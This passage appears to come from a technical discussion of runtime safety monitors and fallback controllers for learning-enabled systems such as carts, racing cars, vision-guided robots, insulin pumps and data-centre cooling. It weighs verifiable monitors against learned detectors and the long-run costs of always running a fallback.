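Whether the safety case can avoid verifying the learned model depends largely on the type of monitor. For the cart that must stop before a wall, the monitor calculates a stopping distance, and the safety proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. The safety case then relies on a component that engineers can verify, which is also the idea behind ASTM F3269. A learned anomaly detector, however, may be as hard to verify as the model. It can still reduce risk, but the designers have to support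 the miss rate they claim for it with failures collected where the system is used.

Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, try to narrow the gap. Their monitor predicts the vehicle's path and checks it against a written safety rule, such as avoiding collisions, instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. It adjusts its error margins and keeps learning as conditions change. In two case studies with racing cars, it caught most violations in good time but raised more false alarms. The rule is explicit and easy to review, but the predicted path still comes from a learned model.

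Sinha and colleagues describe the same choice in controller design. Conventional safety filters treat the learned controller as untrusted and check every command against a backup that uses no machine learning. This check requires reliable knowledge of the machine's state, which a robot that depends on a neural network to interpret camera images loses when that network fails. Their method relies on the network except in rare failures. It can therefore control machines that a conventional filter cannot, but its safety depends on how often the monitor misses a failure.

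A fallback that is safe for an hour can still be a poor controller over a year. Preset insulin rates leave glucose too high or too low more often, which damages health over time, and a drone whose fallback is to land would never deliver anything if the fallback always ran. These drawbacks answer a more radical objection, that a fallback safe enough to take over in an emergency should run all the time because the system would then have no misses, false alarms or switches.

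The original monitor's 4.45 harmful events per 100,000 hours amount to one every 22,500 hours, or about two and a half years of continuous use. If the preset rate caused none of these events, the model would be worth using only if two and a half years of better glucose control outweighed one of them. It plausibly would if the event were a few hours of high glucose, but not if it were a coma. A learned cooling controller in a data centre mainly saves electricity, so the operator should leave the fallback on unless the controller's designers can show that it adds almost no risk of overheating.
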